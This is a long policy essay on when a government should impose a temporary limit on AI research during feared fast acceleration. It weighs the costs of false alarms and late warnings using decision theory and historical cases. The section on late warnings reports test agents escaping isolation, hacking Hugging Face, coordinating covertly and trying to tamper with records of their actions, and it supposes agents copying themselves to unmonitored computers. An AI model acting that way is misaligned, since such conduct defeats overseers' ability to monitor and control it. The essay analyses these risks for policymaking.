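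The rule does not depend on bell curves. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives it from the ROC curve, where expected loss is lowest at the point whose slope equals the required likelihood ratio. His example is a hazard, such as a freezing day, that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. For an ROC curve of a different shape, he finds that the best false alarm rate is 8 percent. His formulas imply that the hit rate would be about 48 percent and that roughly one warning in six would be correct.

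The rule minimises the average loss, but some people care more about avoiding a terrible month. When Stephenson instead chose the setting that minimised the worst 1 percent of monthly losses, the best false alarm rate rose to 23 percent. A government with a similar aversion to the worst outcomes would set its trigger below the break-even point, and should say so openly as part of its risk tolerance.

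Whoever estimates the probability should leave such caution to whoever sets the threshold. If CAISI thought the chance of fast acceleration was 6 percent but reported 12 percent to be safe, the Secretary would impose a limit even though CAISI's real estimate was below her 10 percent threshold. That threshold already accounts for misses being worse than false alarms, so the caution would be counted twice. Roulston and Smith make a related argument about weather services. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning has to guess the costs of everyone who hears it, but people who are given a probability can apply their own costs.

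### When an error can be large or small

The calculation so far treats every miss as equally bad, but a response that starts a week late probably does less harm than one that starts a year late. A loss function can account for this by assigning a loss to each size of error. The function is asymmetric if being late gets a larger loss than being early by the same amount.

Suppose the government must decide now which month its response will begin. Suppose also that its forecasters expect fast acceleration to start around month 27, with their uncertainty following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. This curve gives a 4 percent chance of a start before month 6, which matches the prior in the running example.

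The simplest asymmetric function is piecewise linear. It charges a fixed amount u for each month the response is early and another amount v for each month it is late:

- loss = u × (months early), if the response begins before fast acceleration
- loss = v × (months late), if it begins afterwards

Putting off the response by a month avoids u if fast acceleration hasn't started and adds v if it has. The government should therefore wait until the probability that it has started reaches u / (u + v), which has the same form as p*. If a month late is nine times as bad as a month early, the right date is the 10 percent quantile of the forecast, when there is a 10 percent chance that fast acceleration has begun. Here it falls just before month 12, more than a year ahead of the expected start. The date is month 17 if the ratio is 4 and month 2 if it is 49.

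*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that the quantile is the best choice under this function whatever the shape of the forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) identifies all the functions for which a quantile is the best choice: the piecewise linear ones and versions of them that stretch or squeeze the scale, for example by making a month's delay matter more in some years than in others.

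A piecewise linear function makes the tenth month of delay no worse than the first. That seems wrong for a feedback loop, where each month's progress makes the next month's faster. The economist Hal Varian devised an alternative in the 1970s for valuing real estate. He called it LINEX, because the loss is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

loss = b × (e^(aΔ) − aΔ − 1)

Here Δ is how many months late the response is, and is negative if the response is early. The constant b sets the overall scale, and a sets how lopsided the function is. If a is 0.2, being six months late is about twice as bad as being six months early. Being a year late is about 5 times as bad as being a year early, and for two years the ratio is about 30.

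*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) gives the best choice for a bell-curve forecast as the average minus a × variance / 2, where variance is the standard deviation squared. In the example, that is 27 − 0.2 × 144 / 2, or between months 12 and 13. This is close to the piecewise linear answer only because of the value chosen for a.

The functions differ more in how they treat uncertainty. Suppose the forecasters still expect a start in month 27, but the standard deviation grows from 12 months to 18. Under piecewise linear loss with a ratio of 9, the best date to respond moves from month 12 to month 4. Under LINEX, the best date is now more than five months in the past, so the government should respond at once. LINEX gives so much weight to very long delays that greater uncertainty about the start date is itself a strong reason to respond early.

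Neither function fits fast acceleration exactly. LINEX captures how delay compounds, but its losses grow indefinitely, whereas a response that is too late to help can't become any less useful. Both functions also assume that an early response stays in place until it is needed. The limit in the running example expires after six months, so imposing it a year too soon would be a false alarm. The functions are better suited to open-ended measures, such as embedding auditors or preparing an emergency order.

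Asked when fast acceleration will begin, one expert may give the average of the dates she considers possible, another the median, and a third an early date because he doesn't want to be caught unprepared. Gneiting argues that anyone requesting a single forecast should first state how they will score it or which quantity they want. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who knew exactly how the price was generated with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error because the statistician had forecast the average. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and for this asset the median was less than half the average.

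Zellner mentions a study in which nearly all of the forecasters had underestimated inflation. They might have been irrational, the period might have been unusual, or they might have deliberately forecast low because overestimating would have been worse. He concludes that we can't tell which from the errors alone. Similarly, a trigger that usually fires too early may be working as its designers intended. To fault it, a critic would have to show that they had misjudged the costs.

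### If the loss has no limit

Some people who think fast acceleration could end in human extinction might refuse to put any limit on B. As B grows, p* shrinks towards zero. Without a limit on B, any probability above zero would justify a response, and the alarm would stay on permanently.

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem for climate change in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009). He argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when nobody can confidently say how bad the worst outcomes might be. The expected loss may then be infinite, because the size of extreme losses grows faster than their probability falls. He called this result the dismal theorem.

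One answer is that responding could also have grave consequences. Limiting research in one country might hand the lead to a less careful developer elsewhere, or delay an AI system that would have helped to stop a pandemic. If a tiny chance of unlimited loss is enough to justify a limit, the same reasoning forbids any limit that carries such a chance itself. When C and B are both infinite, the formula for p* is undefined. Critics of Pascal's wager raise a similar objection. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God, but a different god might reward unbelievers, so the same argument would also support unbelief. The two dangers may not be equally large, but anyone who counts a tiny chance of unlimited loss on one side has to count it on the other.

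The response may also fail, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. If the loss really is infinite, a limit with a 1 percent chance of preventing it still has an infinite expected benefit. Failure solves the problem only if a permanent alarm would itself make the response useless. This happens in a model by Roulston and Smith, which assumes that fewer people obey warnings when more of the warnings are false. A service that warns all the time gets no compliance, so it prevents nothing. In the simplest version of the model, the best threshold stays at about 58 percent even as the cost of protection becomes negligible compared with the loss.

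That figure rests on a convenient assumption about how quickly people lose patience, and on high and low probabilities being equally common. Companies under a legal order are also less free to ignore it than villagers hearing a cry of wolf. But Congress could repeal the order, and a limit that lasted for years would give companies more reason to move their research abroad. It still seems right that the value of B for one six-month limit doesn't carry over to a limit that never ends.

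The remaining answer is that losses are finite. Stephenson assumes this for weather, where a storm can't destroy more than there is. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, but someone who counts lives, including those of future generations, can still get a very large but finite number. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he also showed that the theorem implies a willingness to spend $10 trillion to remove a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. That spending would break even only if the strike cost $10^24, which is billions of years of world output at today's level. Nobody spends money this way, and although their behaviour isn't conclusive, since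 people also neglect some unlikely disasters that they ought to insure against, a rule that implies such spending is probably flawed.

A finite loss can still keep the alarm on nearly all the time. If B is 999 in the running example, p* is one in a thousand. The trigger then fires at any score above −1.74, which gives a false alarm rate of 96 percent. So the government also has to ask how much of the loss this particular response would avoid.

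Suppose fast acceleration would bring some chance of a catastrophe worth 10,000 units. If a six-month limit reduced that chance by 10 percentage points, it would avert an expected loss of 1,000 units at a cost of 1, so B would be 999. If the limit reduced the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, B would be 9, and the threshold would be back at 1.40. Two people who agree about how bad the catastrophe would be, but disagree in this way about how much the limit would help, would therefore want different triggers. One would want the limit in force almost permanently, while the other would wait for a 10 percent probability of fast acceleration.

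## What a false alarm costs

In the running example, the loss from a needless six-month limit counts as one unit, and every other loss is a multiple of it. A government needs some idea of how big that unit is to tell whether the avoidable loss is nine units or two. A false alarm loses money, but it may also make people less willing to believe the next one, give officials powers they keep, or lead a rival state to act on a danger that isn't there.

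### The halts of 2026

No government appears to have limited AI research because of automation, so the closest evidence comes from companies that interrupted their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026 in response to security and training problems. The most serious incident was in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

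Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Work on the tasks, with a fresh check for each one it had repaired |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | That training, though its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
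| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both, on 1 October |

Neither company put a dollar figure on these stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring, which continues after the stop, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and that its product teams stopped developing most new features.

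The halts show that a large company can stop important training and restart it within weeks. They also had some benefits. Anthropic found faults in more than 10 percent of its training tasks during the spring freeze. OpenAI used its September pause to have AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

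These halts are a poor guide to the cost of a six-month limit, though. Each company chose what to stop, carried on with other research, and could restart whenever it judged the safeguards good enough. Sales figures don't help much either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, even though the summer pause fell in that quarter. But customers were paying for models Anthropic had already released, so any loss from delayed research would come later. The halts also weren't false alarms, since the companies were responding to problems they had found.

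### A rough price for six months

We can still estimate the order of magnitude of the cost. Under the limit, companies would move spare computing capacity to customers or safety work, so no computers would have to stand idle, but the capacity is presumably worth less to them there.

Every input below is an assumption. The computing costs are loosely based on Anthropic's share prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available. Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or about $0.9 billion a month on average. Together, the two contracts come to about $4 billion a month. The middle estimate uses $5 billion a month for each of five companies.

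| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs per company per month | $3 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Share of computing that the limit diverts | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Value lost when it is diverted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Result: computing wasted over six months | $2 billion | $15 billion | $96 billion |
| Share of researchers' time wasted | 10% | 20% | 50% |
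| Result: pay wasted, for 2,000 researchers per company at $1 million a year | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly benefit of better models to users, beyond what they pay | $100 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Delay before users get them | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
| Result: benefits lost through delay | $8 billion | $33 billion | $200 billion |
| **Total** | **$11 billion** | **$50 billion** | **$300 billion** |

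The table values the blocked research at what it costs the companies. It counts only the benefits to users beyond the price they pay, because counting the full benefits would count part of the same loss twice.

The middle estimate is about $50 billion, most of it from the delay to users. The high estimate assumes that six months of limits would set AI back by a full six months, which is closer to the effect of a halt.

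The uncertainty makes a large difference to the trigger. Suppose the limit would prevent $500 billion in losses if fast acceleration were real, which is ten times the middle estimate, as in the running example. The break-even probability is then 10 percent using the middle estimate, about 2 percent using the low one, and 60 percent using the high one.

Money is also a bad measure of some delayed benefits. If AI helped to produce a medicine that saved 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by two months would lead to nearly 17,000 more deaths. Clinical trials and manufacturing account for much of a medicine's development time, so a two-month delay to AI models would probably delay the medicine by less than that. But anyone who expects such medicines soon should put C well above $50 billion.

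The estimate leaves out the lead that American companies would lose to foreign rivals, whom an American limit wouldn't bind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, are four months behind the best closed ones. A two-month delay would use up half of that lead, and a six-month delay would more than erase it. The real lead may be longer, because American companies often haven't released their best models.

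The companies take this danger seriously. Anthropic has said it would slow or pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. Companies have an interest in exaggerating the harm limits would do, which is a reason to have someone else estimate it.

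### Powers and who they fall on

The closest thing to a government-imposed limit came in June 2026, over cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to provide information about carrying out an attack. On 12 June the Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more powerful relative, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

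*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports Anthropic's argument that any sufficiently capable model, including some from other companies, could have found the same weakness. If so, suspending two models did little to make the world safer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and it could reasonably claim that its order led to them. People still disagree about whether this was a false alarm, and a research automation trigger could easily lead to the same disagreement.

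The effects lasted longer than the order. Some users complained that the new safeguards blocked basic biology questions and routine coding. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a continuing risk that the government could turn the company's models off "whenever it sees fit", which could hurt the company's plans to sell shares. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. People might therefore suspect that the June order was a reprisal, though the earlier dispute doesn't show that it was.

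Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favourite. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. The trigger in the running example offers some protection because it covers every company above a certain size and ends after six months. But a Secretary could keep the power by repeatedly making new findings, and a limit on automated research would still do the most harm to whichever company had automated the most.

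The administration's public position makes a false alarm more politically damaging. In late September 2026 President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration still controls the Department of Commerce after the Democrats' victory in the midterms, and the June order shows that it will stop a model when it sees a security threat. But a Secretary who imposed a limit after Trump's statement and turned out to be wrong would embarrass the president as well as the department. She would probably want much more evidence than the break-even probability requires.

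### Whether people stop listening

Many officials worry that people will learn to ignore real alarms after hearing false ones. Tornado warnings are a good way to study this effect because the United States issues many of them and about three-quarters are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Earlier warnings prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce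 casualties just by making its warnings more or less sensitive.

That is a large effect, but the study didn't observe what people did when they heard a warning, and surveys that ask them have had mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to report taking shelter. But their beliefs about how often warnings were false bore little relation to their county's actual false alarm rate, so it is unclear how that rate could have influenced them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's false alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

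An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer gave advice, and the proportion of false alarms varied between groups. People made worse decisions when the proportion was very high or very low, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

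Together, these studies suggest that the effect exists but is probably modest at ordinary levels of error. About 78 percent of alarms in the running example are false, which is close to the rate for tornado warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn's result is another reason to publish the probability along with the alarm.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The trigger in the running example would raise a false alarm about once every six and a half years. Few people would hear enough false alarms to get used to ignoring them, but officials could remember a single expensive mistake for decades.

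In early 1976, an outbreak of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killed one soldier. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which they associated with a similar virus. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. When vaccinations began on 1 October, the virus had shown no sign of spreading beyond the base.

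More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Doctors had been reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job early in 1977.

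In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review written for the government, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticized officials for, among other things, deciding more than they needed to in March and having no proper plan for changing their minds. The government had to order vaccine early because making it took months, but it didn't have to decide then to vaccinate everyone. It could have stored the vaccine until there was evidence that the virus was spreading. Sencer and Millar, who had led the effort, still thought thirty years later that overreacting was better than doing too little when lives were at stake. Stockpiling would have met much of that concern, although vaccinating people after an outbreak had begun would have taken weeks.

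Sencer's dismissal suggests why findings about the public may not apply to officials. A family hearing a tornado siren has minutes to decide and little information. The Secretary of Commerce would have analysts, access to the evidence and time to ask how probable the event is, so she would have less reason to dismiss an alarm just because the last one was wrong. But she might lose her job over a false alarm, a risk the family doesn't face. The officials at Nevado del Ruiz were afraid of raising a false alarm even without a previous one.

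Experts can also become too ready to dismiss warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly treated some alerts about training tasks as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. An OpenAI rule now works against this. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most urgent kind is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A government could adopt the same principle for responses that cause little disruption, but applying it to a six-month limit would mean restricting research whenever the evidence was unclear.

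### How a rival might read the alarm

When the Secretary declares that fast acceleration may be under way, foreign governments may conclude that an American company is about to gain an enormous advantage and that they have little time to stop it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a deterrence proposal on this fear. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. A rival might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if those failed, could go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

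If the proposal works as intended, a false alarm is dangerous because it looks like evidence that a state has stopped holding back. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that governments can't reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a breakthrough in algorithms or imagine one that hasn't happened. In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because the proposal relies on a threat to attack first rather than to retaliate, and this gives both sides a reason to hurry in a crisis.

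On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive launch of Soviet nuclear missiles. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. After the story reached the press, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to protest at how dangerous the mistake had been.

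After an alarm about AI, governments would have days or weeks to talk to each other, whereas NORAD had minutes. But NORAD's officers could look for the missiles themselves, and a foreign government has no comparable way to check whether progress inside an American company is accelerating.

The limit itself might reassure a rival, since a country about to use a decisive advantage would be unlikely to order its own companies to slow down. But the rival would have to believe the companies were obeying. Chan and colleagues recommend research on verification, norms for reporting early warning signs, and war games. These preparations would also make a false alarm easier to explain.

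Even a small chance of provoking an attack could make up most of the cost. If a false alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a conflict that did $10 trillion of damage, this would add $10 billion to C, or a fifth of the middle estimate. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would add $100 billion, twice all the other costs together. Nobody has good evidence for either probability, so whoever sets the trigger should state the one they are using.

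### Rehearsals and averted disasters

Some of what a government spends on a false alarm isn't wasted, because people learn from responding to it. After the June order, Bove reports, Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test its most advanced models before release and began working on a common scale for the severity of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An alarm about research automation could similarly show whether inspectors can get into the data centres, whether companies understand the order, and which officials in foreign governments respond. If that knowledge made a later response more effective, C would be smaller than the total expense. But a planned exercise could teach many of the same things for much less, so not all of this counts as a benefit of the false alarm.

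It may also be impossible to say whether an alarm was false. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The work may have succeeded, or much of it may have been unnecessary. Some countries that had spent little also had few failures, which suggests waste, but they may have been using software that others had already repaired.

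The swine flu alarm is easier to judge because the virus had failed to spread for months before anyone was vaccinated. A limit on AI research would take effect at once, so there would be no similar period to show what happens without it.

The better the response to an alarm works, the less anyone can learn from seeing no acceleration afterward. In the running example, about 22 percent of alarms are right. Suppose the Secretary imposes the limit and no fast acceleration follows. If the limit always prevents fast acceleration, she learns nothing from the quiet period, and the probability that the alarm was right is still 22 percent. If the limit works only half the time, a correct alarm would still be followed by acceleration in half the cases, so the quiet period is some evidence of a false alarm. The probability that the alarm was right then falls to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.78), or about 12 percent.

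The Secretary could learn more by lifting the limit in stages, with auditors watching. If progress sped up sharply each time a company gave more computing power to automated research, the alarm was probably right. If it continued at its old pace, the alarm was probably false, although six months of safety work could have changed the result. Before the limit began, she would need to write down what she expected to see in each case, since afterwards her critics and her staff would have reasons to interpret the results in their own favor.

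## What a missed or late warning costs

The other term in the loss ratio is B, which is 9 units in the running example because the limit causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10. That assumes the limit starts in time. A late limit prevents less of the loss because it can stop further research but can't remove the AI systems that companies have already built.

How much less a late warning helps depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues worry that AI could create dangers faster than society can prepare for them. For example, it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A limit imposed after such an AI system exists could still hold back a more dangerous successor while vaccine production caught up, so the limit would lose its value gradually.

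Losing control of AI systems could suddenly make a limit on research ineffective. In the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. If more capable agents set up copies of themselves on unmonitored computers, an order to OpenAI would not stop them. Chan and colleagues also fear that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Limiting research after that would not restore the earlier military balance.

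### The price of each month

Suppose every two months of delay halves the share of the loss that the limit can prevent. The break-even probability is then 10 percent divided by that share. The last two columns use the 4 percent prior and the indicator from the running example.

| Months late | Share of the 10 units prevented | B | p* | Threshold | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9 | 10% | 1.40 | 54% |
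| 2 | 50% | 4 | 20% | 1.94 | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.5 | 40% | 2.60 | 14% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 80% | 3.79 | 1% |
| 7 | 9% | Below 0 | None | None | None |

The later it is, the more certain a government should be before imposing the limit, because a late limit does as much harm as an early one but less good. By the seventh month it does more harm than good, and the government would do better to secure the most capable models or cut their internet access.

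The table also applies to a government that gets its warning on time but needs two months to draft an order and find inspectors. Its B is 4 from the start. Over 1,000 six-month periods, a trigger with an immediate response saves about 117 units compared with never responding. With a two-month lag, even the best threshold saves only about 28, roughly a quarter as much. Preparing the order in advance could therefore help more than choosing a better threshold.

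The halving time is an assumption, and the limit's value might instead drop suddenly, as the value of evacuating Armero did when the mud arrived. But if the date of the drop is unknown, the expected value falls in much the same way. If the limit had a 30 percent chance of becoming useless each month, its expected value would fall to 49 percent of its starting value after two months and 24 percent after four.

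### How fast the loop could run

Two months is a short time in ordinary AI policy, but it could be a long time during fast acceleration, depending on how quickly the feedback loop runs. Chan and colleagues try to calculate that speed.

They use A for the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work a company can get from its computers. After full automation, they assume, the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

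A^(λ − β)

where λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

The central estimates for three subfields of AI, whose *r* ranges from 1.2 to 1.9, average to a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time A doubles, progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the second doubling takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Progress becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. At that point, software would advance as far in five weeks as it does in a year today.

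Most of this acceleration comes late. By the same formula, the pace doubles after nine or ten months, reaches four times today's after about 14 months, and reaches ten times today's only three months later. A government that waited until the pace had quadrupled to commission an 11-week investigation like METR's would get the results at about the time the pace reached ten times today's.

The tenfold figure covers only software. In Anthropic's illustration, better algorithms and more computing power contribute equally to ordinary progress. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power grew at its usual rate, overall progress would be about five and a half times as fast, and a year's worth of ordinary progress would take nine or ten weeks. The fourfold overall pace in the running example requires software to improve seven times as fast as today, which happens in about month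 16.

All of these dates are sensitive to the estimates behind them. The 90 percent ranges for *r* in the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values below 1, at which the tenfold pace would never come. If the gap between λ and β were half as large, the tenfold pace would take about 32 months to reach instead of 17.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates might be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates come from, so some of the progress credited to better software may have needed bigger computers, which would make *r* too high. The estimates also leave out most improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. One study counted researchers by the number of people publishing in a field, and this could bias the result either way. Economists have tested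 such formulas on growth of a few percent a year, and there is little reason to trust them at rates many times higher, where this formula, taken literally, gives infinitely good software around month 19.

Long training runs would also be an obstacle. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month run would span as much progress as two and a half years do today, so its design would be badly out of date before it finished.

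The 17 months also start only at full automation, which has not happened. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains are still too small to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

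Even so, governments are slow by comparison. The table converts the time that four past government actions took into the equivalent amount of AI progress at today's pace, if AI advanced at a steady four or ten times that pace.

| Action | Time | Progress at 4 times the pace | Progress at 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic obeys the order to suspend two models, June 2026 | Less than a day | Up to 4 days | Up to 10 days |
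| METR investigates Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | 10 months | 2 years |
| Congress considers the FRONTIER Act, July to December 2026, without passing it | At least 4 months | 16 months | Over 3 years |
| The US goes from announcing swine flu vaccinations to starting them, 1976 | At least 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |

The timing of the June order doesn't include how long officials took to decide on it, but it shows that a government can act within a day if it already has the power and knows whom to order. Passing a law or negotiating access during fast acceleration would take too long.

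International agreement would probably take even longer. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree a compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. He called AI's approach to self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point". Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling in less than five months. At that rate, after a year of talks, AI could complete cyber tasks more than five times as long.

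### Choices that can't be undone

Governments may have reason to wait even if delay is very harmful, because waiting also brings information. The value of that information depends on which mistakes people can correct later.

A decision is irreversible if nobody can recover what it gave up. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a way to value avoiding such decisions, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Suppose someone can either preserve or develop a piece of wild land. If she preserves it this year, she can still develop it next year, when she will know more about what it is worth as wild land. But if she develops it now, she will learn the same facts too late to preserve it.

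Economists call the worth of being able to use what she learns the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means the average over everything she might learn. In the first term she learns before picking the better choice, while in the second she picks using only averages. The difference can't be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. The difference doesn't depend on her disliking risk, but it is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

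Suppose that a limit on scaling up automated AI research only delays it, and that there is a 20 percent chance that scaling up is dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 10 units no matter when companies do it. A six-month limit causes a loss of 1 unit, and making it permanent adds 3 more.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow scaling up now | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Limit for six months, learn nothing, then allow it | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 |
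| Limit permanently | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Limit for six months, learn whether it is dangerous, and extend the limit only if it is | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 |

A government should allow scaling up now if it expects to learn nothing, but impose the limit if it expects to learn the truth. Limiting research is worth 1.4 units more with learning than without it, and this difference is the quasi-option value.

Real tests might miss the danger. If they detect it with probability q, the expected loss from the limit is 3 − 1.4q, so the limit is better than scaling up at once only if q is above about 71 percent. Anyone who proposes a pause to learn more should therefore name the tests and estimate how likely they are to detect a real problem.

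The limit can have irreversible effects too. If a six-month pause gave a foreign rival a lead that American companies could never win back, the loss would continue after the pause ended. Even with perfect tests, the limit in this example is better by only 0.4 units, or $20 billion at the middle estimate of C from the previous section, so a permanent loss larger than that would reverse the decision. Regulation may also outlast its purpose, because the officials and companies that benefit from it will defend it.

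Climate policy has the same two problems. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delaying emissions controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine whether to act or wait. In one study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, quasi-option value favoured conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same may be true of AI, in which case officials should estimate the losses before refining their estimates of the value of flexibility.

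### What economists conclude about speed

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a technology that may do irreversible harm. In the model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. The best plan in the model is to start with the industries where damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows.

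Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent probability that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times those industries' output. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduces the probability from 20 percent to about 8. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

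Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. The damage it could do increases with its capabilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, missing the first few years loses little of the total. This result depends on the damage being large. In industries where the disaster would destroy less than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

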